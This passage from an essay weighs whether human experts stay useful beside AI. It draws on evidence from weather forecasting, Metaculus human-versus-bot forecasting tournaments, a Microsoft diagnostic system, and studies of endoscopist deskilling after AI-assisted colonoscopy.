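However, the claim that people are the source of human values gives much less reason to keep specialists in the loop. A pathologist is not the source of the facts about a tumor, and a model's predictions about it may become more accurate than hers. The claim does support a role for patients, since correctly predicting that a patient would agree to an operation is no substitute for her consent. It supports a role for specialists only where they set the standard themselves, as the lawyers do. A hospital may also want a specialist to be accountable for a decision, even if a model could have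 predicted it.

### Weather forecasters and professional forecasters

Weather forecasting is a good test of the argument because weather services store their forecasts and the outcomes arrive within days. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) compared an American government center's forecasts with those of the computer models available to its forecasters. Over two decades, the forecasters did 20% to 40% better than two American models at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. They did 5% to 15% better than the leading European model. But they did not beat the best software forecasts, which combined many model runs and corrected for the models' usual errors.

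A weather forecaster may know from experience that a model predicts too little rain on one side of a mountain range, but software can learn the same thing from past forecasts and outcomes. AI weather models are already trained on decades of past weather, so forecasters' advantage over older models doesn't carry over to them. To show that they still add something, forecasters would have to improve on an AI forecast that software had already corrected.

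Forecasts of politics, business and other events have changed much faster. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared professional forecasters with AI bots in tournaments since 2024. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten bots that had done best on other questions made forecasts on the same 99 questions, and Metaculus combined each team's forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest scores.

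| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The score is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 61% when the other team gives it 50%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%. The professionals' lead showed no sign of shrinking until the middle of 2025, and then it almost disappeared within a year. In the individual rankings for summer 2026, professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

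Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots could not have caught up by copying them. The argument from recorded corrections doesn't account for this. Experts who refuse to label cases for a model may still lose their advantage if developers can improve the model in other ways.

Professionals who only tie with the bots may still improve a combined forecast. Suppose the professionals give two events probabilities of 90% and 50%, the bots give them 50% and 90%, and both events happen. The teams tie, but the average of their forecasts is 70% for each event, which beats either team by about 4 points per question. The real data may leave some room for such a gain. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The comparison between the teams doesn't show how well they would do together.

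Other evidence suggests that AI matches or beats skilled human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system ranked above them on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those.

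Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers ordinary forecasting questions more or less settled in AI's favor and asks how well the results extend to other kinds of questions. One kind is conditional, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody learns the answer, so neither people nor models get much feedback on such questions. The lack of feedback might give experts a longer-lasting role, but it also makes it hard to show that they are good at answering these questions.

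### A diagnostic system that asks its own questions

Many doctors have an advantage over a model because they can question the patient. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, removes part of that advantage by asking questions and ordering tests itself. King and Nori (2025) report in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

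The comparison probably exaggerates how far physicians are behind the system. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the test used interactive versions of 304 cases, and the 21 physicians, all generalists, got 19.9% right. They had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists, all of which doctors can use in practice.

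These accuracy figures don't measure what a physician could add to the system. If the physicians were right as often on the cases the system missed as they were overall, they would correctly answer about 20% of that 15%, and someone who always knew whether to believe the physician or the system would reach about 88% accuracy. The true maximum for physicians working under the same restrictions is probably lower, because cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for physicians too, and no real rule for choosing between the two is always right.

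A simulated patient is also easier to question than a real one. The journal's cases come from written records, so somebody had already examined the patient and decided which findings to write down. The study is good evidence that software can choose the next question and interpret the answer, but weaker evidence that it can replace the person who first notices that something is wrong.

### Losing the skill

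An expert may also lose her role by getting worse at the task, even if no model has learned to replace her. She then becomes less useful while people still rely on her.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four Polish centers. At the end of 2021, the centers introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

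Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, although after adjustment that rate was not clearly lower than the one before AI.

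Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and attentive without it. If so, trials that compare endoscopists with and without AI may exaggerate its benefits. In these centers, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but only because unaided detection had fallen. Any test of a human-AI team has the same problem if the people on the team already use AI every day.

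Other explanations are possible because the study compared results before and after AI was introduced, without a control group of centers that never introduced it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed up capacity for patients on the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, including those done with AI. Endoscopists may have been rushing, but the study had no data on how long each examination took.

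The later patients were also somewhat younger, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or older. The two centers with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

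The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a lasting effect. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

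| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance after using AI differed significantly from its performance before. The inexperienced endoscopists did better with AI, but there is no clear evidence that they learned anything lasting from it. They were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall of about 5 points.

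The trial doesn't directly contradict the Polish study. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. That would reassure a hospital that planned to remove the software, but most hospitals that buy it presumably intend to keep it.

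Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for deskilling. One candidate is regular work without AI. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half their later colonoscopies that way, so if they did lose skill, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

A loss of skill would also damage the feedback that experts give to models. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 28.4% of a group of patients have an adenoma that a careful endoscopist would find. If the endoscopists now find adenomas in only 22.4%, the model will look overconfident, and recalibrating it to their findings will lower a correct prediction by about a fifth. The hospital could not tell from the records alone whether the model or the endoscopists had changed. It would need an independent check, such as a second endoscopist who examines some of the same patients without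 knowing what the first one found.
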